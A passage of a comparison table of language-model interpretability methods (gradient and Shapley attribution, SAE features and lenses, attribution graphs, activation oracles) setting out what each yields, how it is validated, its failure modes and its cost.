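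| Gradient and Shapley scores | A score for each input word | Cause, but only relative to a chosen baseline | Deleting or keeping the top words | Methods disagree, and short selections may be no better than random | One backward run for a gradient; up to thousands of runs for Shapley estimates |
| SAE features and lenses | Named concepts or single words | Activation | Changing a feature or swapping a word's direction | Wrong names, and no account of how the concepts connect | Low for a lens; an SAE requires training and labeling |
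| Attribution graphs | Paths between features | Cause, once an intervention confirms the path | Suppressing or swapping features | Parts of the computation remain unexplained | Training a replacement model, then analysis by hand |
| Activation oracles and NLAs | Answers or descriptions in free text | Activation, if other evidence confirms the claim | Known answers, and comparison with the text alone | Invented details and paraphrases of the input | Training a reader, then generating text for each query or activation |
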